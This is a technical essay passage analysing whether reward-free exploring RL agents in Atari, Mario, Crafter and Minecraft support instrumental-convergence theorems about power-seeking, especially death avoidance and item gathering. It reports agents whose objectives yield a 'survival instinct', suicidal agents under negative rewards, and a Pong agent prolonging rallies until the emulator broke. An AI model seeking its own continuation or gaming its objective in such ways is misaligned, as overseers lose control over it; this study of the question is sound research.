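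- **The state records running visit counts.** Every step raises some count, so the agent never returns to the same enlarged state. It can't stay in any state forever, even in the pit. Corollary 6.14 requires at least two states that the agent can stay in, so it no longer applies. The number of states is also infinite, which the theorems don't allow.
- **The state records the whole history, including the agent's actions.** Suppose the agent has two buttons, and that they still register in the pit but do nothing there. Ten steps after the first move, there are 1,024 possible histories on the left and 1,024 on the right. Each side contains a copy of the other, so the vote is tied. If the state recorded only the sequence of places, there would be 1,024 histories in the garden and one in the pit.

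In the last case, the garden's advantage depends entirely on whether one counts a dead agent's button presses as part of the state.

The theorem applies to the first version, but even there we learn little about exploration from it. If the agent gets a bonus of 1 for each first visit and nothing afterwards, going left and going right each bring it to two new places. Both are worth γ + γ², so the agent has no reason to avoid the pit. The majority in the theorem is a majority of the rearrangements of this bonus, and most of those do not reward novelty. One of them might reward the agent for staying in the pit once it is familiar, but not for discovering it.

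### State entropy is not a sum of state rewards

State entropy is further from the theorems than a changing bonus, because it isn't a reward for individual states. In the garden, an agent that always stays on one plot has a long-run entropy of 0 bits, whichever plot it chooses, while one that divides its time equally has 1 bit. With fixed rewards, an agent that divides its time equally gets the average of the two plots' rewards, which can't be higher than both. No assignment of fixed rewards to the plots can therefore reproduce the entropy objective.

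Hazan and colleagues handle this by solving a series of ordinary problems:

1. Estimate how often the current mixture of policies visits each state.
2. Give each state a reward that is higher the more rarely the mixture visits it.
3. Find a policy that is approximately optimal for this reward.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight, and start again.

The third step is the kind of problem the theorems describe, with a fixed reward on states and a near-optimal policy for that reward. But the next round replaces the reward, and the final mixture of policies need not be optimal for any of the rewards used. In the garden, one round might produce a policy that stays on the first plot. The reward for the second plot then rises, and the next policy stays on that plot instead.

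The mixture draws one of its policies at the start of a run and follows it throughout, so its visits may be even across many runs although each run stays mostly on one plot. Averaging across runs can produce strange optima. In an example by Viteri and colleagues, an agent has two actions. The first sends it to one of two states at random. The second sends it to whichever of the two matches an unknown fact, revealing the fact. The agent can't leave either state. At every discount rate between 0 and 1, the policy with the highest state entropy takes the first action.

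Both actions in that example lead to states without an exit, so the agent isn't giving up a longer life. But one can change the example so that it does. Suppose a door drops the agent into one of four pits at random, and the alternative is the garden. The long-term entropy across runs is 2 bits for the door and at most 1 bit for the garden, so an agent that maximises entropy goes through the door.

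Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, instead seek high entropy within a single run. They prove that deterministic policies that use the history can achieve the best result, which policies that look only at the current state generally cannot. Finding the best history-based policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example in which a history-based policy spreads its visits perfectly evenly in every run.

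An agent in a hallway between two rooms has to remember which room it visited last if it is to alternate between them. Turner and colleagues define an agent's options through policies that depend only on the current state, so their definition excludes this behaviour.

Turner and Tadepalli's more general result also covers non-optimal behaviour, but it requires a parameter that one can rearrange. State entropy treats all states alike, so relabelling the states doesn't change the objective. Its orbit therefore has only one member, as does the orbit of the all-zero reward function, which Turner and Tadepalli exclude.

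### The circularity objection

If an exploring agent keeps its options open, critics can object that it is only doing what it is rewarded for. The instrumental convergence thesis is about means that serve many different goals. An agent rewarded for reaching many states will prefer places from which it can reach many states, whether or not those places are useful for anything else. Its preference therefore doesn't show that keeping options open helps with most goals.

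The clearest case is path-occupancy maximisation, the objective that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose. Their agent tries to make its future sequence of actions and states as varied as possible. The value of a state s is

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ · (α · H(action | state) + β · H(next state | state, action)) ]

where E is the average over everything that may happen from s onwards. The first term measures how randomly the agent chooses its actions, the second how randomly the environment responds, and α and β set their weights.

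Unlike state entropy, this quantity adds up step by step, but it still isn't a fixed reward on states because the first term depends on the policy. The second term depends on the environment's transition probabilities, so one can't move it to another state without changing the environment.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues model death as a state where the only available action is to stay. Both entropies are then zero, so death has a value of 0, the lowest possible value because entropies are never negative. If α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99, an agent with nine actions can collect up to ln 9, or about 2.2, for every step it is alive, for a discounted total of up to about 220. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues remark that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct".

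This instinct comes from the decision to give a dead agent only one action. If all nine actions remained available after death, the agent could choose among them uniformly at random, collect ln 9 per step forever, and have no reason to stay alive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also report that when they measure the randomness of the agent's actions relative to a uniformly random policy, the number of available actions no longer matters. The best policy is then a random walk that does not avoid states without an exit.

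*Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* describes the proposal as inverting the usual picture, so that rewarding states become a means to continuing to live and explore. If continuing to live is already part of the goal, the agent's survival is not evidence that other goals require it.

Defenders of the evidence can reply that the bonus does not reward items or survival as such. For example, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues placed an agent in a grid of four rooms with a small food source in each. The agent could store up to 100 units of energy. It lost one unit per step, gained ten at each visit to a food source, and died when it ran out. Its objective contained no term for food, yet it went to the food with little or no randomness when its energy was low. When it had enough energy, it wandered through all four rooms, whereas an agent that moved at random died before seeing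 much of the grid. A simulated four-legged robot also went straight to its food source and then made random excursions.

Burda and colleagues' agents receive no penalty for dying. Death is "just another transition" for them, and they have reason to avoid it only if it leads somewhere boring. If dying opened up new screens, the exploration bonus would encourage it.

The reply shows that food and survival can be means to exploration, but not that they are means to goals unlike exploration, which the convergence thesis requires. The reply is also weaker when the bonus rewards the behaviour more directly. In path-occupancy maximisation, survival follows almost immediately from the definition, while eating depends on how the environment uses energy. In Crafter, the inventory is part of what the agent sees, so a bonus for new observations can directly reward collecting an item, even if the item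 has no further use.

### A corridor and a room

Reaching many states and having high POWER do not always go together, even in a small environment. If they did, the behavior of exploring agents could never show which of the two they were pursuing.

An agent can enter either a corridor or a room from its starting state, and it can't return from either. The corridor has ten states in a row. The agent must move forward at every step until it reaches the last state, where it stays forever. The room has three states, and at each step the agent can stay where it is or move to either of the other two.

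| | Corridor | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Different states the agent can visit in ten steps | 10 | 3 |
| Highest state entropy over ten steps (natural logarithm) | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| Highest state entropy over 100 steps | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| POWER of the first state, with independent uniform rewards | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Share of reward functions for which entering is optimal, with γ near 1 | about 1/4 | about 3/4 |

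Over ten steps, the agent in the corridor visits each of its ten states once, which gives an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. The agent in the room has only three states to visit, so its entropy can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10. Splitting ten steps as evenly as possible among those states gives 1.09.

The room has higher POWER than the corridor, which reverses the earlier ranking. An agent in the corridor has no choices, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. In the room, it can go to the best of three states and stay there, which gives 3/4. When γ is close to 1, almost all the value comes from the state where the agent ends up. There are four such states, three of them in the room, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The room is therefore optimal for about three quarters of reward functions.

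The corridor gives higher entropy than the room only in runs of up to 36 steps. After the tenth step, the agent keeps revisiting the same state, which lowers its entropy, and from 37 steps onwards the room gives higher entropy. A longer corridor would delay this reversal, since a run of T steps through a corridor of T states has the maximum entropy of ln T. An agent that instead maximises a bonus of 1 for each first visit enters the corridor at every discount rate between 0 and 1, because it collects the bonus ten times there and three times in the room.

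The corridor's last state is terminal, so Corollary 6.14 implies that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward avoids that state. An agent that maximises state entropy over ten steps goes there, because it passes through nine new states on the way. If the room had ten or more states, the agent could also reach an entropy of ln 10 there, and both branches would score equally under the objective.

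## Avoiding death without reward in Atari and Super Mario Bros.

Turner and colleagues take their example of agents avoiding death from a study by Burda and colleagues, who trained agents with curiosity as the only reward. The 54 environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated-robot tasks and two three-dimensional mazes. The agents did not receive the game score. They also received no signal when an episode ended, so the algorithm kept counting reward from one game to the next.

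### Scores, episode lengths and deaths

Burda and colleagues compared the curious agents' scores with those of an agent that acts at random to see what the curious agents had learned. Agents with action-guessing (inverse-dynamics) features beat random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those with features from a fixed random network did so in 70%. They were ahead for most of the training in about 71% and 67% of the games, respectively. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score in such games has little to do with exploration, or that the agent explores them badly.

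These percentages are a poor measure of survival, since a player cannot die in Ice Hockey or Pong. The agents' avoidance of death is a separate observation. Burda and colleagues' closest measure of lifespan is average episode length, which they plot for eight Atari games and Mario.

Even episode length can be misleading. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and the curious agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent was maximising the number of bounces. With curious agents on both sides, the rallies became so long that the emulator broke down, cycling through background colours and no longer responding to the agents' actions. Breakout is a better case because a player who misses the ball loses a life, so staying alive also helps the agent score.

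Pathak and colleagues had already seen something similar in Mario, where an agent trained on curiosity alone crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. They suggest that an agent sees only a small part of the game if it keeps getting killed, and its bonus there soon runs out. A pit 38% of the way through the level stopped the agent. Jumping across takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and since the agent always fell in, it never received a bonus from the far side. Burda and colleagues trained a curious agent for much longer, with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, and it discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

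An agent that gets this far must have become good at staying alive. But Mario can reach new screens only by getting past enemies and pits, so avoiding death is hard to separate from making progress.

### Why the researchers removed the end-of-episode signal

Suppose an agent receives the same bonus c at every step of its life, whatever it does. At γ = 0.99, an endless life is worth

c/(1 − 0.99) = 100c

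If the algorithm receives an end-of-episode signal, it counts everything after death as 0. The bonus c contains no information about the game, but its sign then determines whether the agent should try to survive. With c = +1, the agent compares 100 for living forever with 0 for ending the game, so it should stay alive as long as it can. With c = −1, it compares −100 with 0, so the best policy is to end the game at once.

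Burda and colleagues point out that a constant reward of +1 per step is enough for a high score in some games, including Breakout. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea for an Atari baseline, an agent that gets a small constant reward per step and keeps the end-of-episode signal. Curiosity has the same problem because prediction error is a squared distance and so is never negative. With the end-of-episode signal in place, a curious agent would have a reason to survive even if its bonus had nothing to do with novelty.

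Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this calculation for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards. They show that, for an agent that maximises value, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above zero, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

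Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 is therefore enough to turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally does not change which policy is optimal, but it does here because the rewards after death stay at zero.

### Three treatments of death

The theorems and the experiments differ in what happens after the agent dies. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, death is a terminal state with its own reward, which the agent keeps collecting. An end-of-episode signal instead sets all reward after death to zero. In the curiosity study, the agent starts a new game.

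The table shows the value of dying now at γ = 0.99 if every state, including the final screen, gives the same bonus. The value of staying alive is 100 with a bonus of +1 and −100 with a bonus of −1.

| Treatment of death | Reward after death | Value of dying, bonus +1 | Value of dying, bonus −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | The final screen's reward, at every step | 100 | −100 |
| Cut-off | None | 0 | 0 |
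| Reset | The rewards of a new game | 100 | −100 |

When the bonus is constant, only the cut-off gives the agent a reason to prefer life or death. With a terminal state, its preference depends on how the final screen's reward compares with the other rewards it could get. With a reset, it depends on how rewarding the start of the game is.

In the paper that introduced random network distillation, Burda and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with the exploration bonus alone. Agents whose reward continued after a game over found more rooms and reached higher scores than those whose reward stopped. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 led agents to find still more rooms, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

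Burda and colleagues had expected this. They imagine a player, Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room, though she will probably die in the attempt. If a game over reduces all her future reward to zero, she may be too cautious to try. They argue that the real penalty for dying is having to replay the familiar opening.

Suppose the attempt succeeds one time in ten, the secret room is worth 40, playing safe is worth 5 and a new game is worth 3. With the cut-off, the attempt is worth 0.1 × 40 = 4, less than the 5 from playing safe, so Alice should play safe. With a reset, the attempt is worth 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7, so she should try it. The experiment fits this account, but it measured rooms and scores, not how often the agents died.

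### Counting options after a reset

If the game restarts when the agent dies, death puts very few states out of reach. The agent got to where it died from the start of the game, so it can also reach from the start any state it could still have reached from there. An agent with fixed rewards can therefore return to where it died and continue.

The value an agent can lose by doing so has a simple upper limit. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and after dying the agent can return to the state s in k steps. Let W be the highest value obtainable from a state, excluding that state's own reward.

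1. After dying, the agent can return to s and then do whatever was best there. The rewards on the way are not negative, so W(death) is at least γᵏ · W(s).
2. Dying therefore lowers W by at most (1 − γᵏ) · W(s), and W(s) is at most γ/(1 − γ).
3. POWER is the average of W over reward functions, multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ.

Putting these together gives

POWER(s, γ) − POWER(death, γ) ≤ 1 − γᵏ

For k = 1, this is the same limit that Turner and colleagues prove for moves the agent can reverse in one step. For k = 100, the limit is 0.63 at γ = 0.99, 0.10 at γ = 0.999 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999, and it approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1, POWER depends only on the long-run patterns the agent can reach, which are the same before and after death, so counting options gives the agent no reason to avoid dying. Corollary 6.14 doesn't provide a reason either, because it concerns states where the agent can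 stay forever, and a game that restarts has no death screen of that kind.

Real agents use discount rates like 0.99, where the limit allows a sizeable loss, and someone could cite this in defense of the theorems. But the loss comes entirely from delay, so a harmless detour of 100 steps could cause an equal loss.

A reset can even make death the choice that leaves more options. In the five-place game, with independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, an agent in the garden can't leave but can settle on the better of two plots, which gives it a POWER of 2/3. If the pit leads back to the hall, an agent in the pit can still go to the garden, or it can circle through hall, ledge and pit forever. This gives it a higher POWER of 13/18, or about 0.72.

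Montezuma's Revenge has a similar trap. According to Burda and colleagues, the first level has four keys and six doors. Any key can open any door, but only once, and the player needs two keys to get into the final room. A player who has used up the keys elsewhere can reach that room only by starting again, so option counting favours a game over.

### The familiar restart

Burda and colleagues explain their agents' behaviour without referring to options. Dying takes the agent back to the beginning of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well, so the bonus there is small. In Breakout, each hit makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the bricks return to their original uniform rows.

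Suppose the first 100 steps of a game give a bonus of 0.1 each and every later step gives 1. At γ = 0.99, an agent that stays alive after the opening gets a discounted return of 100. If it dies and restarts, its return is about 43, with roughly 6 from the opening and 37 from what follows. If the opening also gave 1 per step, dying would not reduce the return.

If this explanation is right, the agent avoids death only while the place it has reached is more novel than the start. The effect should be weak early in training, when everything is new. It should also be weaker in a game like Crafter, where every episode begins in a different world. Burda and colleagues inferred the explanation from watching their agents and did not test it by changing where a game restarts.

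Several other observations fit this explanation better than a general tendency to survive. Pathak and colleagues took an agent trained on the first level of Mario and tested it on the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After another 1.5 million training iterations on the third level, with curiosity as the only reward, the distance fell to 98. They explain that the agent could not get past a difficult point, so its curiosity reward ran out and its policy slowly degenerated, which they compare to boredom. The agent's skill at getting through a level did not last once it stopped leading to anything new.

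Death and danger can also be novel. Burda and colleagues plot the random-network bonus over one game of Montezuma's Revenge, and it jumps when the agent loses a life or narrowly escapes an enemy. They also noticed that agents trained on both the score and the bonus often began interacting with dangerous objects once they had collected all the points they could reliably get. These agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, passed between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. An agent that only tried to live as long as possible would avoid the skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to get into, so the agent has seen few of them.

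### Measuring lifespan

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues later studied lifespan more directly. They compared agents that try to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible with agents that receive a reward of 1 for every step they are alive. They made the rewarded agents act at random some of the time, and chose how often so that both kinds lived equally long on average.

In one test, a mouse has to reach food while a cat chases it. The variety-seeking mouse and the mouse rewarded for survival both learned to lead the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. The variety-seeking mouse circled in both directions about equally often, while the other eventually went clockwise up to 90% of the time. In another test, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and dies if the pole tips too far or the cart reaches the edge. The agent rewarded for survival held the pole nearly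 upright, the safest position. The variety-seeking agent swung it from side to side and sometimes came close to the edge.

Because the researchers matched the lifespans, these comparisons show how differently two agents can behave while living equally long, but not which objective leads to a longer life. In one variation, though, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the controls unreliable on half of the track and gave the agent an extra bonus for unpredictable outcomes. The agent then spent more time on the unreliable half, and depending on the settings, this could shorten its life considerably.

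The mere fact that agents of this kind avoid death follows almost immediately from their objective, so *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) adds little by again describing them as avoiding terminal states.

### Agents that avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tried the opposite bonus. Their agent keeps a statistical model p of the states it has seen in the current episode, and its reward for a new state s is

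bonus = log p(s)

This is higher for more familiar states. They reasoned that in many environments things go wrong by themselves, so an agent has to act skilfully just to keep its surroundings predictable.

Tetris is such an environment, since new pieces keep falling whatever the player does. Berseth and colleagues used a small board of 40 cells, and their model tracks how often each cell has been filled. A cell that has been filled half the time contributes log 0.5, or −0.69, whether or not it is filled now. A cell that has been empty 95% of the time and is still empty contributes only −0.05. The agent gets about −28 per step if all 40 cells are like the first, and about −2 if they are all like the second. It therefore does well by keeping the board nearly empty, which requires clearing rows.

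After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and no longer died. It did as well as an agent trained with a penalty for dying. Agents with a curiosity bonus got worse at the game as they trained, building ever more varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them.

The results were similar elsewhere. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the surprise-avoiding agents learned to dodge fireballs, while the novelty-seeking agents did worse over time. A simulated humanoid that started out sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge when its bonus was for familiarity, but jumped off when its bonus was for novelty. Curiosity thus leads to survival in some environments and failure in others, depending on where the new observations are.

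But the surprise-avoiding agents needed help to survive. In Doom, they at first learned to end the game as quickly as possible, because a new game brought them back to a familiar starting point. Burda and colleagues use this same return to a familiar start to explain why curious agents avoid death. In Tetris, an agent could likewise end the game early by piling pieces into a single tower. If death cuts off the reward, the agent has a further reason to do so, as with the constant −1, because the bonus in Tetris is the logarithm of a probability and so is never above zero.

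Berseth and colleagues therefore trained their agents in episodes of a fixed 500 steps, which death could not end. In Tetris, a full board was cleared and the episode continued, with the agent keeping its record of past boards. In Doom, they switched on "god mode", in which the player cannot die. The Tetris agent did learn to avoid losing, but the Doom agents learned to avoid damage that could not kill them.

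The two kinds of agent also usually succeed in different games. Berseth and colleagues expect their surprise-avoiding agent to do poorly in most Atari games, where little changes unless the player acts. To check this, they measured how varied the screens were under a surprise-avoiding agent, a novelty-seeking agent and random play. They then added the two agents' signed differences from random play, so a negative total means that the surprise-avoiding agent reduced variety by more than the novelty-seeking agent increased it. The total was −45.6 in Assault, where the surprise-avoiding agent hid on the left of the screen and was good at shooting ships, and +14.3 in Berzerk.

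The two bonuses are also not exact opposites, so an agent can pursue both. Curiosity compares a screen with everything the agent has ever seen, whereas Berseth and colleagues' familiarity bonus compares it only with the current episode. On a simulated treadmill, the humanoid did not learn to walk well from the familiarity bonus alone, but it walked better and stayed on longer when the researchers added a novelty bonus.

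## Collecting items without reward in Crafter and Minecraft

Atari games give the player few things to collect, so they provide little evidence on whether exploring agents also gather resources. Most of the evidence comes from Crafter, which has a technology tree of materials and tools.

### Crafter's benchmark without reward

When introducing Crafter, Hafner tested two agents that never received the game's reward. One used random network distillation (RND), and the other was Plan2Explore, which seeks situations where its predictors disagree. Hafner trained each for one million steps with each of ten random seeds. A third agent chose its actions at random. The two exploring agents kept counting their exploration bonus across episodes, so death did not cut it off.

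The table gives the percentage of training episodes in which each agent did each activity at least once. The rows go from the random agent's most frequent activity to its least frequent.

| Achievement | Random | RND | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking up after sleep | 93.6% | 7.8% | 47.8% |
| Collecting a sapling | 50.2% | 34.1% | 25.5% |
| Placing a plant | 44.6% | 21.4% | 14.0% |
| Collecting wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 46.8% |
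| Drinking water | 9.3% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| Placing a table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Eating a cow | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Making a wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Making a wood sword | 0.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Defeating a zombie | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Collecting stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Collecting coal | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The two exploring agents, RND and Plan2Explore, both drank water about five times as often as the random agent and collected wood about twice as often. Placing a table requires wood. The exploring agents placed one in about a third of the episodes in which they had collected wood, while the random agent did so in less than a fifth of its own.

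The exploring agents rarely got further than placing a table. None obtained iron, but neither did agents trained on the reward. Hafner writes that exploring agents occasionally made stone swords, but the reported success rate is 0.0%, so they must have done so in fewer than one episode in 2,000.

#### How to add up the achievements

How much better the exploring agents did than random play depends on how one combines the rows. If sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i in percent, Hafner computes

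score = exp( (1/22) · Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

The scores are 1.6% for the random agent, 2.0% for RND and 2.1% for Plan2Explore. RND's improvement in collecting wood, from 24.4% to 49.6% of episodes, raises its score only about as much as obtaining a diamond in 1% of episodes would.

Adding up the success rates without the logarithm gives the average number of different achievements per episode. By this measure, the random agent ranks first instead of last, with about 2.3 achievements, compared with 2.1 for Plan2Explore and 1.9 for RND. Its lead comes entirely from the achievement for sleeping and waking up. Without that achievement, RND leads with 1.8, followed by Plan2Explore with 1.6 and the random agent with 1.3.

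Hafner also reports the task reward that each agent would have earned per episode in the last 100,000 steps of training. It was 2.1 for both Plan2Explore and the random agent but only 0.7 for RND. Each agent's spread was large, at 1.3 or more, and the achievement for waking up could account for more than half of RND's shortfall. Still, 0.7 is a poor result for an agent that had been exploring for 900,000 steps. Hafner remarks that agents without a task reward may stop pursuing an achievement after a few repetitions, which is why the benchmark counts successes over all of training.

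#### What the exploring agents did less often

The exploring agents did everything in the table more often than the random agent, except for the three things the random agent did most often, which they did less often. A novelty bonus would produce this pattern, because whatever an agent does all the time soon becomes familiar.

A general tendency to gather useful things would not explain why the agent stopped collecting saplings and sleeping. Saplings are a resource, since the agent can plant them and eat the fruit several hundred steps later, and sleep keeps it from losing health through tiredness. An agent that was looking after itself should have kept doing both.

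Three rows are limited evidence, and an agent can hardly improve on a success rate of 93.6%. The low figure for waking up is also ambiguous, because an agent that fell asleep and died before waking would not get the achievement.

#### Did they forage in order to survive?

According to a figure caption in Hafner's paper, Plan2Explore forages for food and defeats monsters more often than random play "to ensure longer survival". The success rates give little support to this. Plan2Explore ate a cow in only 7 of 1,000 episodes, compared with 4 for the random agent, and neither agent ever ate a plant, so Plan2Explore was not surviving on food it found. It defeated a zombie in 2 episodes, compared with 1 for the random agent.

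Water is a better candidate, since the exploring agents drank in about half of their episodes. Drinking can prolong an agent's life, but a lake is also something new to look at, and a drink changes the water level shown on the screen. The success rates can't separate these effects. They also don't show how long episodes lasted, so it's unclear whether drinking helped agents live longer or agents that lived longer just had more time to find water.

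Agents exploring Atari games may survive because death returns them to a familiar start. That reason is largely missing from Crafter, where every episode starts in a new world. An agent that finds little new in a grassy plain may gain novelty by dying. But death also empties the inventory, so an agent that has just built a table and a pickaxe would lose the chance to see what it can do with them.

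### Later agents in Crafter

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, trained two other exploring agents, NovelD and APT, for a million steps each, with 13 seeds. They used a modified Crafter with more daylight and without five of the most advanced actions. NovelD receives a large bonus at the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar regions, while APT uses the nearest-neighbour version of state entropy. Instead of an image, both agents received their inventory, their status levels and labels for the cells around them.

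An agent trained to stay alive and unlock achievements did better than both on most measures of exploration. Lidayan and colleagues also measured how varied each agent's situations were. They defined a situation as the cell in front of the player, the inventory, and any recent gain in food, water, rest or health. On this measure, however, NovelD did about as well as the reward-trained agent. This is some of the better evidence that a novelty bonus can lead an agent to hold many different combinations of items, although the measure also counts variety in the cells the agent faces.

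APT did worse than the other trained agents on the same measure, which is surprising because its bonus is meant to encourage varied states. It seeks variety in a compressed representation of the game, where two inventories that differ by a pickaxe may be close together. An entropy bonus doesn't guarantee that an agent will collect items, even when the inventory is part of its input.

#### C-TeC's bonus for unpredictable futures

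C-TeC, the method of Mohamed and colleagues that rewards unpredictable futures, computes its bonus as follows:

1. Take a state s and an action a from the agent's stored experience.
2. Pick a later state from the same run, usually one that came soon afterwards.
3. Train two networks to turn (s, a) and the later state into points. The training moves points that belong together closer and pushes mismatched points apart.
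4. Use the remaining distance between the two points as the bonus.

If the networks captured the statistics of the stored experience perfectly, the average bonus would be

bonus = H(later state | s, a) + E[log p(later state)]

where p is the share of stored experience that a state makes up. The first term is high when many different things may happen next. The second is high when those things are already familiar.

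For example, suppose that ten familiar situations each make up about a tenth of the agent's experience, and a rare one makes up 1%. Using natural logarithms, a state that may lead to any of the ten with equal probability gets a bonus of 2.3 − 2.3 = 0. A state that always leads to the same familiar situation gets 0 − 2.3 = −2.3, and one that always leads to the rare situation gets 0 − 4.6 = −4.6. In its ideal form, C-TeC therefore favours states that could lead to many different situations over states that reliably lead to a rare one. In practice the networks make mistakes, which can raise the bonus for states where they have not yet learned what tends to follow.

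This makes C-TeC hard to use as evidence for instrumental convergence. RND rewards unfamiliar screens, so an RND agent might collect wood only as a means to reach them. C-TeC, however, rewards varied futures directly, so an agent that collects wood because wood makes more things possible is doing what its bonus encourages. The circularity objection applies as it did to path-occupancy maximisation.

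#### Results in Craftax-Classic

Mohamed and colleagues tested C-TeC in Craftax-Classic, a faster reimplementation of Crafter. They compared it with random play, RND, the curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues (ICM), and E3B, a count-based method. All the agents trained for a billion steps, a thousand times as many as in Hafner's benchmark. Their input was 1,345 numbers describing the inventory, the agent's condition, and the blocks and creatures in view.

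C-TeC unlocked more achievements than the other methods, as measured by the sum of the success rates for all the achievements the game counts, including collecting, fighting and sleeping. A higher total therefore doesn't have to mean more items. In Hafner's benchmark, random play would have come first on the same measure because of its success rate at waking up.

The bonus that Mohamed and colleagues call "forward-looking" covers mainly the next few steps in Craftax-Classic. They weighted a state t steps later by 0.3 to the power t, so about 97% of the weight falls on the current state and the next two. The reinforcement-learning algorithm adds up the bonuses with a discount rate of 0.99, which lets the agent plan further ahead, but it would do the same with an ordinary novelty bonus. The forward-looking bonus itself doesn't measure whether a piece of coal will be useful 200 steps later.

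#### Forward-looking and backward-looking bonuses

Mohamed and colleagues also compared C-TeC with ETD, a 2025 method that rewards an agent for moving far from where it has been. ETD stores the states from the current episode, estimates how many steps lie between each one and the present state, and uses the smallest estimate as the bonus.

Neither agent received a task reward. C-TeC did significantly better than ETD in Crafter, but the results in three robot environments were mixed. The two methods were about equal in one maze, C-TeC was ahead in another, and ETD was better at moving a cube with a robot arm. Mohamed and colleagues tried several settings for C-TeC and kept the best overall, but ran ETD with its published settings, which may have favoured C-TeC.

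They suggest that C-TeC did better in Crafter because it prefers states that can lead to many futures. To illustrate the difference, they built a small tree in which an agent can move to the left child, move to the right child or stay. One step below the root, attempts to move further down fail 90% of the time. After 20,000 episodes, C-TeC preferred to wait there, where it could still reach several different states, while ETD continued to the deepest node and tried to stay there.

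In Crafter, the first behaviour would resemble keeping a stock of wood, and the second would resemble climbing the technology tree as far as possible. Mohamed and colleagues did not test whether the agents in Crafter behaved like this. In a second example, the agent chooses between two branches of the same shape and has no further choices afterwards. One branch carries it quickly to the end, and the other holds it back at random. C-TeC took the fast branch and ETD took the slow one. A preference for keeping choices open can't explain C-TeC's choice, since neither branch offers any. C-TeC favours the fast branch because its futures there match its stored experience better.

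#### Experience that other agents can use

Keller and colleagues also tested their 24 intrinsic objectives in Craftax-Classic, using images and five million steps of exploration. The best combination reached 51% of the return of an agent trained on the task. Many entropy and competency objectives gave no benefit over random exploration.

These percentages measure how well a separate policy performed, not what the explorers collected. Keller and colleagues trained one such policy alongside each explorer to earn the task reward inside the explorer's world model. An explorer could therefore do well by picking up each item a few times, so that the world model learned what happens, and then ignoring it.

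Keller and colleagues do show that exploring agents can gather experience that is useful for a goal they never had. One of their explorers used an objective called Never Give Up, which combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime. They took the world model and stored experience from this explorer and trained a new policy on the task for 500,000 steps. It reached a return of 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The new policy began each episode with an empty inventory, so the benefit came from knowledge of the game rather than from items the explorer had collected.

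C-TeC lost its advantage in this study. Pretraining with it improved later learning by 0.8% of a task-trained agent's return, compared with 17.7% for simple prediction error. These figures are averages over Craftax-Classic and two versions of a walking task, each with three kinds of world model. They don't contradict the original result, because Keller and colleagues changed parts of C-TeC to fit their system and measured something different. But they do weaken the case that the forward-looking bonus in general improves exploration of survival games.

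### Minecraft

Few studies of Minecraft are strictly reward-free. The most direct comparison is in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020), which ran each agent for 12 million frames in Treechop, a Minecraft task that rewards breaking and collecting blocks of wood. One RND agent never received this reward, so the reward only measured how much wood it collected.

| Agent | Average wood reward per step |
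|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0012 |
| RND without the wood reward | 0.0013 |
| RND with the wood reward | 0.0011 |
| PPO, trained on the wood reward alone | 0.0012 |

The RND agent without reward scored highest, but it beat random play by only one unit in the last decimal place, which rounding could largely explain. Matusch and colleagues take this lead as a sign that exploration helps, though they report a single figure per agent with no measure of spread. Even the agents that received the wood reward did no better than random play. Matusch and colleagues attribute the low figures to short training, which was limited by a slow simulator. Because the agents didn't learn to collect wood even when rewarded for it, the experiment can't show whether they would collect it for other reasons.

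The same study found a clear effect in Montezuma's Revenge, where RND without the score earned hundreds of times as many points per step as random play.

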